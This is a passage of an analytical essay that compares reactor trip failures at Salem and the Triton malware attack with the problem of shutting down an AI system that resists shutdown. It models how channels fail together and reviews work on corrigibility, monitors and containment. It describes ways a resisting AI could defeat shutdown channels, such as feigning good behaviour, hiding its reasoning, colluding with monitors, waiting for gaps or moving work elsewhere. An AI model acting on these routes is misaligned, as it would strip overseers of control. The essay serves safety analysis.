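The same two breakers had failed to open on 22 February. That evening, operators were switching the plant's electrical supply when part of the plant lost power. The outage cut off a reactor coolant pump, the main feedwater pump's controls and the normal lighting, and many alarms went off. The supervisor saw that the steam generators would soon run low on water and ordered a manual trip. The automatic trip signal came at almost the same moment, and the manual trip followed 3.6 seconds later. The reactor shut down, and the operators assumed that the automatic system had worked.

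A computer printout contained evidence that the automatic shutdown had failed. It showed a gap of several seconds between the automatic signal and the opening of the breakers, which should have raised questions because a working breaker opens in a fraction of a second. But staff used the printout only to check the order of events, and the plant's procedures did not require anyone to look at the timing. A manager approved the restart on 23 February with both breakers still faulty, and the same fault caused the second failure, about 50 hours after the first. Staff discovered the first failure only on 26 February, when they reread the printout in response to questions from the NRC.

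Even on 25 February, with no manual trip to obscure the failure, the operators did not immediately believe that the automatic system had failed. According to the task force, they suspected a fault in the indicator that showed a demand for a trip. They shut down the reactor because they saw that the water level was below the point that should have triggered a trip.

The NRC then considered telling operators to trip a reactor by hand whenever they saw conditions that required it, without first checking whether the automatic system had responded. E. Epler, a consultant to the subcommittee, called this dangerous because an immediate manual trip would conceal failures of the automatic system. NRC staff replied that operators should not investigate a fault while the reactor is running, and could check afterwards what had opened the breakers. That reply is convincing only if someone does check,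 and at Salem nobody had done so properly. Operators of an AI system would face the same problem if they revoked its credentials a few seconds after an automatic stop command. The system would stop whether or not the command had worked, and only a record of the exact times could show which channel had stopped it.

### A different way to open the same breakers

The manual trip succeeded because each breaker also had a second tripping device, called a shunt trip. According to an NRC analysis of the event, the manual signal operated both the shunt trip and the undervoltage device, while the automatic signal operated only the undervoltage device. The shunt trips still worked and opened the breakers that the jammed latches had left closed.

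This diversity covered only one part of the channel. The manual trip relied on the same two breakers as the automatic one, so it would also have failed if the breakers' main contacts had been stuck together. Salem's procedures had further steps for that case. Operators could press a button on the breakers themselves, in a room two floors below and about a minute away, or shut off the generators that powered the rods. They could also inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, into the cooling water.

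Whether operators could safely take a minute to trip the reactor depended on the state of the plant. The reactor was at 20 percent power on 22 February and 12 percent on 25 February. The NRC estimated that after a complete loss of feedwater at full power, operators would have had about a minute and a half to trip the reactor before its pressure exceeded 3,200 pounds per square inch. Above that pressure, valves needed for emergency cooling might deform. NUREG-1000 concluded that the events could have been more serious, and noted that the operators had already been at the right control panel because they were raising the reactor's power.

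### What the 1984 rule required

Regulators had been discussing such failures since the late 1960s, calling them "anticipated transients without scram". An anticipated transient is a disturbance that engineers expect during a plant's life, such as a loss of feedwater. Reactor manufacturers had argued that failures to trip were too unlikely to justify the cost of new equipment. The NRC issued its rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in June 1984. It explained in the Federal Register that existing trip systems used redundant but generally identical circuits and breakers, which made them vulnerable to common-cause failure.

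The requirements vary by reactor type and remain much the same in the current text, eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*.

| Reactor type | A second, diverse system for inserting the rods | Other required equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse pressurised water | No | Diverse automatic systems to stop the turbine and start backup feedwater |
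| Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox pressurised water | Yes | The same |
| Boiling water | Yes | Boron injection, and an automatic stop for the pumps that circulate cooling water |

The new equipment has to be independent of the existing trip system from the sensor's output onwards. The NRC's guidance also set a fairly strict diversity test for the second rod systems, which buying breakers from two different manufacturers did not satisfy. Its requirements for sensors were looser because existing systems already measured several different quantities, such as pressure and water level.

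The rule did not require a second rod system for Westinghouse reactors, the type that had failed at Salem. The task force had recommended one, and considered the Westinghouse design the most vulnerable to common-cause failure because it had the fewest breakers and little diversity. But neither the utilities' proposal nor the NRC's earlier drafts had clearly included it, and the estimated benefit only slightly outweighed the cost. The NRC left it to a separate proposal, and the current rule does not require it. Westinghouse plants generally have more capacity to relieve pressure, so they tolerate a failed trip better than other pressurised water reactors.

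NRC's *Issue 75* describes a cheaper remedy that the regulator ordered in July 1983. Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants had to connect the automatic signal to the shunt trip as well. The regulator also told all plants to test their diverse tripping features independently, because a combined test could pass with one device jammed if the other opened the breaker.

William Kerr, who chaired the advisory subcommittee, questioned whether more equipment was the right answer to poor maintenance and management. His objection is reasonable because a crew that neglects two breakers may neglect a third device too. The task force answered that diversity would address the Westinghouse breakers' sensitivity to a common fault, and that separate programmes would address maintenance and management. Salem supports both positions, because the shunt trips worked despite being in the same neglected breakers,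 but were needed because of that neglect.

By 2003, the NRC's review had found no total failure of a US reactor protection system since the rule. Risk was lower partly because reactors needed the system less often. Automatic trips fell from about four per reactor per year in 1983 to about one every two years from 1997. Estimates of the probability of failure on demand still ranged from about 2 to 57 in a million. According to the review, narrowing this range would probably take many more years of operation because failures are so rare.

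### Triton and the three processors

In June and August 2017, intruders used the Triton malware against safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to a 2022 FBI notice, the US government has attributed the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government. The controllers' job was to monitor the plant's process, not run it, and to return it to a safe state or shut it down if it became dangerous, according to SecurityWeek.

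Each controller had three identical processors, which ran the same program and voted on the result. If a component in one processor failed, the other two outvoted it. A single faulty processor could therefore neither prevent a necessary shutdown nor cause a needless one.

The vote offered no such protection against a change to all three processors. They shared a design, a program and firmware (built-in software), so someone able to alter the software of one could alter the others in the same way. All three would then produce the same wrong output. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis that calls Triton "HatMan", found that the malware added its own instructions to the controllers' firmware. It warned that such malware could interfere with a plant's ability to fail safely.

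The FBI notes that the intruders designed the malware for one controller model running a specific firmware version. Attacking a controller of a different design would have required separate work. Diversity therefore makes an attack harder, but it does not make the defeat of a second controller a matter of chance, as a second random breakdown roughly would be.

Disabling the controllers would not have caused an accident by itself, according to an American assessment relayed by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, but the malware could be very damaging if combined with a second attack on the process. An attacker who controlled both could have disabled the shutdown system and then created the need for a shutdown. At Salem, by contrast, the jammed latches had no influence on when the water level fell and made a shutdown necessary.

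The controllers detected a fault and went into their safe state, which shut down the plant. That December, SecurityWeek reported that two security companies, FireEye and Dragos, had traced the shutdown to the malware. The intruders probably did not intend the shutdown, since it drew attention to malware that would have been more useful to them hidden.

### Defaulting to the safe state

A valve that closes when it loses power defaults to the safe state, as does a controller that stops the plant when it detects a fault in itself. US design criteria require reactor protection systems to fail into a safe state or another state shown to be acceptable. Defaulting to a safe state helps with common-cause failures because designers don't have to predict the cause.

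Salem's undervoltage devices followed this principle but still failed. Losing current should have opened the breakers, but that required a latch to move, and friction stopped it. The shunt trip needs current to open the breaker, so it would not work in a blackout. Using both devices covers both loss of power and a jammed latch, while either device alone covers only one of them.

In the Triton attack, even the default to shutdown depended on software. It worked because the controllers detected a fault, which they might not have done if the intruders had made fewer mistakes. An intruder who can rewrite a controller may also be able to rewrite the checks that would make it shut down, but can't change the gravity that pulls a reactor's control rods into the core.

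Defaulting to the safe state also causes unnecessary stops. For existing boiling water reactors, the NRC considered a larger boron system that would start automatically, and estimated that it would cut the risk from failed trips by a factor of about seven. The system would have cost around $24 million per plant, partly because an accidental injection would put the reactor out of service, and the NRC decided against it. Operators of an AI system would similarly have to judge how many false alarms they could accept before someone switched off the default.

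### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Identical channels protected both plants against random faults. When a shared cause defeated those channels, a device of a different design and a safe default limited the damage. It is less clear how much either measure would help against an AI system that resists shutdown.

After the undervoltage devices jammed, nothing inside the reactor was trying to disable the shunt trips as well. The operators could follow their procedure one step at a time, and engineers had calculated in advance how fast the pressure would rise. An AI system that resisted shutdown might react to the first attempt to stop it by interfering with the next, so its operators could not assume that the remaining channels would still work as they had in tests.

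Triton's intruders could plan and adapt, but they were people outside the petrochemical process, and shutting it down did not stop them from trying again. An AI system that resists shutdown would be both the intruder and the process, so a shutdown that reached every copy would also end the attack. But its operators might get less warning than the plant's owner did, because the system could behave normally while its shutdown channels worked and cause harm only after disabling them.

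## The view that a resisting AI system makes every channel fail together

Some AI safety researchers think adding shutdown channels is the wrong place to start. In their view, an AI system that searches for ways to keep running is a single cause that can act on every channel, however different they are. The best-known statement of this view comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s.

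### A search that should not be running

The *Non-adversarial principle* page on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about AI alignment, proposes that designers build an advanced AI system so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the system has an off-switch, designers should first ask how to make the system want the switch to exist, before asking how to guard it.

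The principle is based on a view of AI as search. A system given the task of putting a strawberry on a plate goes through possible strategies until it finds one that works. If an internet connection would help and the designers have cut it off, the system may search for another, and the designers are relying on that search to fail. This plan, which Arbital sums up as "the AI searches, but doesn't find anything", works only if the designers have blocked every way out, including ways that would not occur to a person. Arbital mentions a computer that gives off mobile phone signals through the timing of its memory accesses, and an AI that talks its operators into letting it out, but adds that neither would now be a surprise because people have already thought of them.

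Adding more barriers does not remove this difficulty. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky describes a designer whose first thought is to surround an AI with 12 layers of Faraday cages (metal enclosures that block radio signals), a software sandbox and 15 metres of concrete. These barriers are diverse in the engineers' sense because they work on different principles. But if the same people chose them all, those people may have overlooked the same way out each time. Their limited foresight would then be a coupling factor that a checklist about cables and maintenance crews would not reveal.

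The principle still leaves room for barriers. Nuclear engineers build a concrete containment shell in case a reactor core melts, but they do not plan to let the core melt and rely on the shell. Arbital recommends that AI developers likewise keep an unfinished system off the internet, but design it as if it might get access anyway. If the system tried to escape, they should be astonished and look for the assumption that had failed.

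### Why a system would resist

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a short reason to expect an AI system to look for ways around shutdown: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), quotes the longer version, in which a sufficiently intelligent machine with the goal of fetching coffee acquires the subgoal of disabling its off-switch. Russell says the same of curing cancer, calculating the digits of pi and "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer stresses "more or less" because his paper explores an exception, a system whose main goal is its own shutdown.

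Russell's argument explains why a system might disable its off switch but gives little indication of how strong that motive would be. If operators interrupt only one task in 100, disabling the switch can raise the chance of finishing a task by at most one percentage point. A failed attempt may also provoke a shutdown, so a system that weighed the consequences well might leave the switch alone. The motive is strongest when operators are likely to step in, and they are most likely to do so when they object to what the system is doing.

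Blocking one form of resistance may lead to another. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general pattern. When designers penalise a system's best option, its next-best option is often a very similar one that the penalty does not cover. In Arbital's example, an AI given the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. The programmers penalise heroin, so it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official lists, and it begins to research a new one. When they penalise machines that administer heroin, it plans to pay people to administer it. Businesses sometimes respond to laws the same way, replacing a banned scheme with the closest legal one.

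Developers might similarly penalise a system for disabling the service that stops inference. The nearest remaining option might be to slow the service down, or to move the work to computers the service does not control. Adding another shutdown channel acts like adding another penalty, because it rules out some options and the search continues among the rest, whereas shielding one gas detector from sea spray does not start a search for ways to make the others fail.

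Arbital gives three conditions for the pattern. The system must choose actions by their consequences or search similarly, the options must be too varied for anyone to list, and the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a designer who forbids a program to play in the centre can check every other square and be sure that none is a substitute.

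### Three routes to joint failure

A resisting system could make every channel fail in at least three ways, and extra channels help against them to different degrees.

In the simplest case, no channel receives a command because nobody notices that the system needs to be stopped. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that the familiar argument for an off-switch depends on people being able to identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. A resisting system can undermine the first condition by behaving well until it has become hard to stop.

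Conitzer sees a problem with any plan to shut down a system once its general abilities become dangerous, because by then the system may already be able to prevent the shutdown. Tripwires, which monitor a system for particular thoughts or actions, work only if their designers know what to look for. Operators who see a warning may still be tempted to keep a useful system running. Extra channels would therefore help only if some of them could detect trouble independently and had their own authority to act.

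A resisting system that found a weakness common to all the channels could defeat every one of them. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) discusses the 13 root servers of the internet's address system, any one of which was meant to be able to keep the service running alone. Fires or hardware faults at different sites would almost never disable all 13 at once. But if every server ran software with the same back door, an intruder who found it could enter all 13 with little more effort than entering one. If corrupting one server could corrupt the others, the intruder might need to enter only one.

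Deception could be a shared weakness of this kind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* concludes that at least four of the seven safety techniques it examines, including the usual training on human feedback, could fail if a model learned early on to feign good behaviour. These are training techniques rather than shutdown channels, but a monitor that judged a model by its apparent behaviour would have the same weakness. The paper also considers another shared failure, in which a monitor that is itself an AI model could collude with the system it is watching.

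A system could also defeat the channels one after another, exploiting a different weakness in each. Extra channels help more in this case because each one adds to the work the system must do. Littlewood and Strigini point out that an intruder would need about 13 times the effort if each of the 13 servers had its own well-chosen password. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) treats the adversary's effort as the security counterpart of the time a component takes to fail. The extra effort may deter an attack, or give operators time to notice the first attempt before the last one succeeds. How much time they gain depends on how fast the system works and whether defeating one channel makes the next easier to defeat.

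Extra channels can also bring new weaknesses. Gashi and colleagues study an electric motor that exchanges encrypted messages with its controller over three parallel links. A spy who only wants to read the messages needs to break into just one link, so each link added for reliability gives the spy another target. Similarly, a new shutdown service would need authority over the computers that run the AI system, and if the system captured the service, it might gain that authority.

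### A model with two kinds of demand

A simple model shows how a resisting system changes the arithmetic of redundancy. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that on any given demand the system resists with probability q, and that if it resists, it defeats each channel with probability d. If it does not resist, each channel fails by accident with probability p. Apart from this, the channels fail independently. For n channels in a one-out-of-n arrangement,

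P(joint failure) = qdⁿ + (1 − q)pⁿ

With three channels, q = 0.01, d = 0.9 and p = 0.01, resistance contributes 0.01 × 0.9³, or 0.00729, and accidents contribute 0.99 × 0.01³, or about 0.000001. The total probability of a failed shutdown is about 0.0073, or one in 137 demands.

An analyst who looked at each channel separately would calculate a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0189. Cubing that figure, as if the channels failed independently, gives 0.0000068, or one in 148,000, which is about 1,000 times lower than the actual joint failure probability of 0.0073. About 39 percent of each channel's failures (0.0073 / 0.0189) affect all three channels at once. This share, the effective beta factor, is nearly twice the highest value that SINTEF suggested for oil and gas equipment.

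Channel failures in this model are dependent because each failure is evidence that the system is resisting. This is true even though the channels share no parts and the system's success against one has no effect on its chances against the next. Before the first channel fails, the probability of resistance is 1 percent. Afterwards it is 48 percent (0.009 divided by 0.0189), so the chance that the second channel also fails is 43 percent. If both fail, the probability of resistance rises to 99 percent, and the third channel fails with a probability of 89 percent. Operators who assume that a failed stop command was an ordinary fault would greatly overestimate the chance that the next channel will work.

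Littlewood and Strigini use a general form of the same calculation. They consider two intrusion detectors, A and B, which face many kinds of attack. On any particular attack x, the detectors fail independently, with probabilities θA(x) and θB(x). Averaged over all attacks, the detectors fail with probabilities QA and QB, but the probability that both fail is

P(A and B) = QA × QB + cov(θA, θB)

The last term is the covariance, which is positive if attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. The q and d model is a special case with only two kinds of occasion, resistance and no resistance. For two channels, the product is about 0.00036 and the covariance about 0.0078, so the simple product leaves out a term about 22 times its own size.

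The table shows the probability of joint failure for different values of d, with q and p still at 0.01.

| Channels | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.99 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0149 | 0.0189 | 0.0198 | 0.0199 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.0082 | 0.0099 | 0.0101 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.0073 | 0.0097 | 0.0100 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0035 | 0.0090 | 0.0100 |

If d is 1, the formula becomes q + (1 − q)pⁿ, and adding channels cannot bring the probability of joint failure below q. If d is just under 1, each extra channel helps only slightly. To bring the probability of joint failure down to one in 10,000, designers would need seven channels if d were 0.5, 44 if it were 0.9 and 459 if it were 0.99. Halving q halves the contribution from resistance whatever d is. People who expect d to be high therefore put their hopes in corrigibility, which would make resistance rare.

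The model's least realistic assumption is that a resisting system's success against one channel is independent of its success against another. This hardly matters when d is high. With three channels and d at 0.9, the Fréchet inequalities put the probability of joint failure from resistance between 0.007 and 0.009, however the successes are related. With d at 0.5, the range is zero to 0.005. The assumption therefore matters most for channels of middling strength, where designers would need to know whether the same skill defeats them all.

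The value of q is the share of demands on which the system resists, which may be much larger than the share of systems that resist. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, of which one resists shutdown, and its operators need to stop 20 agents in a year, including that one. Only 0.01 percent of the agents resist, but q is 5 percent. Yudkowsky similarly observes that many safety measures come into play only after something else has gone wrong, perhaps unnoticed. Testing agents picked at random would therefore be a poor way to estimate q.

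### The dispute over an adversary's probabilities

The model requires values for q and d, and it is unclear whether anyone can supply them. Terrorism analysts have argued over the same problem. The US Department of Homeland Security ranked targets by multiplying threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that an attempted attack succeeds) and the consequences of success. In the shutdown model, q roughly corresponds to threat and d to vulnerability.

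Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that such methods can undermine sensible resource allocation. He is quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* as preferring a two-level model, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly.

Ezell and colleagues defended the formula in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They considered expected losses a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst knows at the time, whether the event is an attack, an earthquake or an engineering failure. On this view, a defender can also express uncertainty about what an attacker will do as a probability.

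Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can use the defender's estimates. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. Attackers who learn the ranking might avoid the two most likely attacks, because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the two least likely, because they may be too difficult. They would then choose the middle one, making the ranking wrong. If they instead choose whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true because they followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

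Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can also do their own research. In another example, attack A has a 30 percent chance of success and attack B a 60 percent chance, and a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one of the attacks to 100,000, or the deaths from each to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attackers, the standard analysis recommends protecting only against B. But if the attackers can find out in advance whether B would work, they will choose B with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise try A. Protecting only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the protection saves 576,000. If the attackers could not learn much from research, the standard advice would be right.

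Past records can mislead too. The table shows invented figures from Brown and Cox for attacks by elite and ordinary members of a group.

| Attackers | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B is the easier attack for both elite and ordinary members. A looks about four times as likely to succeed in the bottom row only because the elite members mostly chose it. A defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If this pushes attackers towards B, the success rate within each group will roughly double. Developers could make the same mistake with shutdown tests. If capable models mostly attacked one channel and weak models mostly attacked another, the pooled results might make the stronger channel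 look weaker.

An attacker's patience also affects the estimate of d. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. The higher the threshold, the more often the attacks succeed, even if the defences stay the same. Suppose that each of three shutdown channels is out of service on one day in ten, independently of the others, so that all three are out together on one day in 1,000. If a system acted at a random time, d would be at least 0.1. If it could see the state of the channels and waited until all three were out, which would take nearly three years on average, d would be 1 on the day it acted. Waiting is risky for the system, since its operators might replace it for unrelated reasons before it acts.

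Ezell objected that small invented examples do not prove that the critics' methods would work on real problems, and that intelligence analysts already take into account what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one counterexample refutes a general claim, and that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have. They also disputed Ezell's appeal to the accuracy targets of a US military project for predicting political crises. An evaluation of the project had found that simple models could nearly meet those targets by assuming that the recent past would continue, even though they missed every start and end of a conflict. Similarly, if q is 0.01, an analyst who always predicts that the AI system will not resist will be right on 99 demands out of 100, but wrong every time the system resists.

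Brown and Cox show that an adversary changes the analysis, but their examples do not rule out probabilities altogether. They recommend modelling what the attacker might learn, which also requires probabilities. The National Academies, in *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), also judged it suitable in principle to treat risk as some function of threat, vulnerability and consequences. That supports using the three factors, but not simply multiplying them.

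Littlewood and Strigini had given a more general defence of probability six years earlier. An intruder acts deliberately, but the owner of a system still does not know when the next successful attack will come, and probability is a way to reason about that uncertainty. They compare the objection that attacks are deliberate to an older one in software engineering, that program faults are systematic and therefore have no probability of causing a failure. In both cases, they argue, critics confuse the mechanism of a failure with the owner's uncertainty about when it will happen. They concede that past records are of almost no use for predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. In their view, a model is mainly useful for comparing designs and exposing an expert's assumptions to criticism.

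The shutdown model has a limited use even when q is unknown. If d is at least 0.9, adding a fourth channel of the same strength to three others reduces the probability of joint failure from resistance by at most 10 percent, whatever the value of q. If analysts can give only ranges, they can follow Brown and Cox's advice to choose the design with the best worst case. Suppose that q could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent, and d anywhere from 0.5 to 0.99. In the worst case, three channels fail together with a probability of 4.85 percent. A fourth channel would reduce this to 4.80 percent, while halving the upper limit on q would reduce it to 2.43 percent. These ranges are invented, but any single values an analyst used instead would be invented too.

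AI developers have one advantage over terrorism analysts because they can run copies of a system through the same situation thousands of times. Researchers have begun to measure interference with shutdown this way.

### From a common cause to certain failure

The non-adversarial argument shows that resistance can be a common cause of failure even when channels share no parts, staff or software. The conclusion that redundancy is nearly worthless also requires d to be close to 1 for every channel, because joint failure from resistance cannot happen more often than q multiplied by the lowest d. If q were 0.01 and three channels had d values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.05, resistance would make all three fail together on at most one demand in 2,000. Some researchers therefore concentrate on finding a channel with a low d.

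Arbital does not give a value for d. It argues that designers could hardly ever be confident that they had blocked every way out, even if they had. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who puts d at 0.001, but it is equally consistent with a true value of 0.2 or 0.99. The principle is mainly about what designers should do first, and it would be sound advice even if most searches for a way out failed. If a company sees its system look for a way around its barriers and still relies on them, it has ignored a serious warning, whether or not the barriers hold.

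The argument about the nearest unblocked strategy is similarly limited. It implies that a blocked system will keep searching, and that a similar option often exists when there are many options. But the next-best way to avoid shutdown may be much harder than the best one, or may take so long that operators notice. Drugs are a favourable example because heroin has many chemical substitutes. Whether a system has as many alternatives to attacking a shutdown channel's weakest point depends on the channel, and designers can try to limit them.

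In the comments on Arbital's page, one critic agreed that forbidding bad options one at a time looks hopeless, but expected that sensible developers would therefore avoid such designs. The critic added that advanced AI systems might not pursue an explicit goal. The reply was that they would probably still end up choosing the best of a rich set of options, whatever their designers intended. This disagreement is mostly about q. A critic who thinks resistance is unlikely can still accept that a system that did resist would defeat most of its channels.

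The value of d also depends on the system, so a channel has no single d. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes this point about nuclear sites. A guard force that would easily beat three attackers may have no chance against ten, so regulators specify the number and skills of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. Similarly, a shutdown channel might have a d of 0.1 against one model and 0.9 against its successor. An operator who keeps the same channels across several generations of models cannot assume that d has stayed the same.

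Bunn was replying to the political scientist Scott Sagan, who had warned that adding guards can reduce security, partly because one of them may be working for the attackers. Bunn agreed that such an insider could be a common cause of failure for a small force. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the other four are in serious trouble. In a force of 20, one traitor should make little difference, and the force is large enough to require two guards for every critical task. So a shared cause need not defeat every defence it reaches. The comparison gives only modest support to redundant shutdown, because an AI system with many copies, unlike a human traitor, could attack several channels at once.

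Bunn proposed settling how many guards a site needs by collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. He acknowledged that such exercises are never fully realistic, because the guards know when one is taking place. In a shutdown test, the AI system is the attacker, and it may recognise the test. It could then leave the channels alone, and its operators would record a value of d that was too low.

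## The view that separate channels still limit a resisting system

Supporters of redundant shutdown can accept that a resisting system may look for a way around every channel and may defeat most of them. But in a one-out-of-n arrangement it has to defeat them all, preferably before anyone notices, and real systems have limited knowledge, time and access. On this view, designers should spend less effort adding similar channels and more on finding one the system will probably fail to defeat.

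### One strong channel among weak ones

In the previous section's model, the system resisted on 1 percent of demands (q = 0.01) and defeated each of three channels with a probability of d = 0.9. All three failed together on about one demand in 137. Suppose that designers keep two of those channels and replace the third with a circuit breaker that a guard opens by hand, for which d is 0.05. A resisting system now defeats all three with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.0405, so

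P(joint failure) ≈ 0.01 × 0.0405 ≈ 0.0004

or about one demand in 2,500. Accidental failures add only about one in a million. Without the breaker, designers would need 31 channels with a d of 0.9 to do as well.

This result barely depends on whether the system's successes against the three channels are independent. Even if every system that defeats the breaker also defeats the other two channels, the probability of joint failure from resistance is only 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The weak channels therefore add little protection against resistance, but they still protect against accidents. The breaker alone would fail on about one ordinary demand in 100, perhaps because the guard was away, and the software channels would shut the system down in nearly all of those cases.

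*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* similarly advises researchers to favour safety techniques that fail under different conditions from the rest, often even over more reliable ones.

A manual breaker should be given a low d only if the whole channel is separate. A guard can open the breaker without any software, just as Salem's manual trip worked without the automatic signal. But if the guard acts only on messages from a monitor that the system can alter, the system can keep the guard from opening it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that designers have overlooked such a connection, and that it would raise the breaker's d to 0.9. The probability of joint failure is then 0.01 × (0.9 × 0.0405 + 0.1 × 0.729), or 0.0011, and two-thirds of it comes from the possible hidden connection. Ruling out that connection would reduce the probability far more than adding a fourth weak channel.

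### Measurements of unlike safeguards

Experiments on AI monitors give some support for preferring unlike channels. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text, and the other four were AI models acting as judges. Yang ran all five on 1,119 examples, including 560 actions that the safeguards should block.

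The rules missed 13.4 percent of those 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 1.4 percent, close to the actual 1.3 percent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent would both have missed 1.1 percent if their errors were independent, but they both missed 5.2 percent, so adding a second judge helped much less than its individual miss rate suggested.

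A safeguard's accuracy alone was also a poor guide to what it would add to other safeguards. When Yang extended the rules to cover cloud services, they missed a fifth fewer dangerous actions, but three judges together had already stopped all the newly caught ones. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86 percent of the dangerous actions, yet it caught two or three that any given trio of judges had failed to stop.

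*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result from Nogueira and colleagues, who had twelve AI models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent. Using different models helped, but their mistakes still overlapped heavily.

None of the actions in Yang's test came from an adversary adapting to the safeguards. An attacker who knew the rules could word an action so that no rule matched it, and even without an attacker, the rules missed 53 percent of one unfamiliar set of examples. The results are therefore good evidence against relying on several similar AI monitors, but much weaker evidence that combining rules with a judge would stop a resisting system.

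### Attempts that operators notice

An attack on one channel may alert the operators while another still works. Suppose three channels each have a d of 0.9, the system attacks them in turn, and operators have a 0.3 probability of noticing each attack in time. The probability that the system gets past one channel unnoticed is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The probability that it gets past all three is 0.25, compared with 0.73 if nobody is watching. With ten channels, monitoring lowers the probability from 0.35 to 0.01. Even similar channels are useful if each gives operators another chance to notice the attack.

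This calculation assumes that operators have an independent chance to detect interference with each channel. If a single monitor detects either the whole attack or none of it, the system gets past three channels with a probability of 0.7 × 0.729, or 0.51. Detection adds more protection only if each channel has its own way to detect interference, such as a tamper alarm on the breaker that reports to someone outside the software team.

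A system that fails without anyone noticing can try again. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, analyse repeated attempts by AI systems to cause a catastrophe. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and operators catch it with probability c, and attempts are independent, the chance of a success before the first catch is

s / (s + c)

With s at 2 percent and c at 10 percent, this is one in six, much higher than the 2 percent for a single attempt. The formula assumes that attempts stop after the first catch, for instance because the developers withdraw all their systems until they have justified the systems' safety again. Clymer and colleagues point out that attempts are not independent, because a system can learn about the controls from an unnoticed failure. They suggest giving the system some practice attempts in tests before measuring its success rate.

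Operators may also check too few actions, or check them too late. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, calls these problems oversight scarcity and oversight latency. If reviewers check one action in 100 at random and an attack takes five actions, they will miss all five 95 percent of the time. If a review takes an hour and the attack takes a minute, checking every action will not stop it. A channel that takes a person ten minutes to reach can slow an attack that requires physical access, but it cannot stop a software attack that finishes before the person gets there.

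The prospect of failure may also deter a system from trying. Carlsmith argues that limiting a system's options can be worthwhile even if some dangerous ones remain, because a system that compares its options is less likely to rebel if rebellion will probably fail. So in the model, lowering d could also lower q. The effect would be weakest once operators had decided to shut a system down for good, because a system that will lose everything by complying may prefer even a 4 percent chance of escape. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, likewise expects strong defences to deter AI systems, but warns that a system expecting to be replaced soon might take large risks.

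### Confinement modelled on a nuclear plant

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) contains the most elaborate proposal for separate layers. A "treacherous turn" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI system that has seemed cooperative turns against its operators. Turchin models the layers on those of a nuclear plant, where the reactor's physics limits the chain reaction, emergency rods stop it, a concrete building contains radioactivity, and distance protects nearby cities. Chernobyl lacked several of these protections, including the concrete building.

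Turchin proposes four corresponding levels for AI. Designers build the system to fail safely, monitor it for signs of a treacherous turn, isolate it from the outside world, and prepare measures against a system that has escaped. The monitors should be able to trigger several kinds of shutdown, including a program outside the AI's control, a separate hardware device and a remotely controlled power plug. In one version, the power goes off unless a person confirms every hour that the system may continue. A system has to block an ordinary stop command only once, but to defeat the hourly check it has to keep forging confirmations or persuading someone to give them.

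Turchin counts about 30 measures across the levels. If each fails 90 percent of the time and the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042. This suggests that many weak measures can be effective together, but the result is very sensitive to dependence. The probability could be as high as 0.9 if any system that defeated one measure defeated them all. Several of Turchin's measures look for warning signs in the system's reasoning, so a system that learned to hide its reasoning could defeat all of those.

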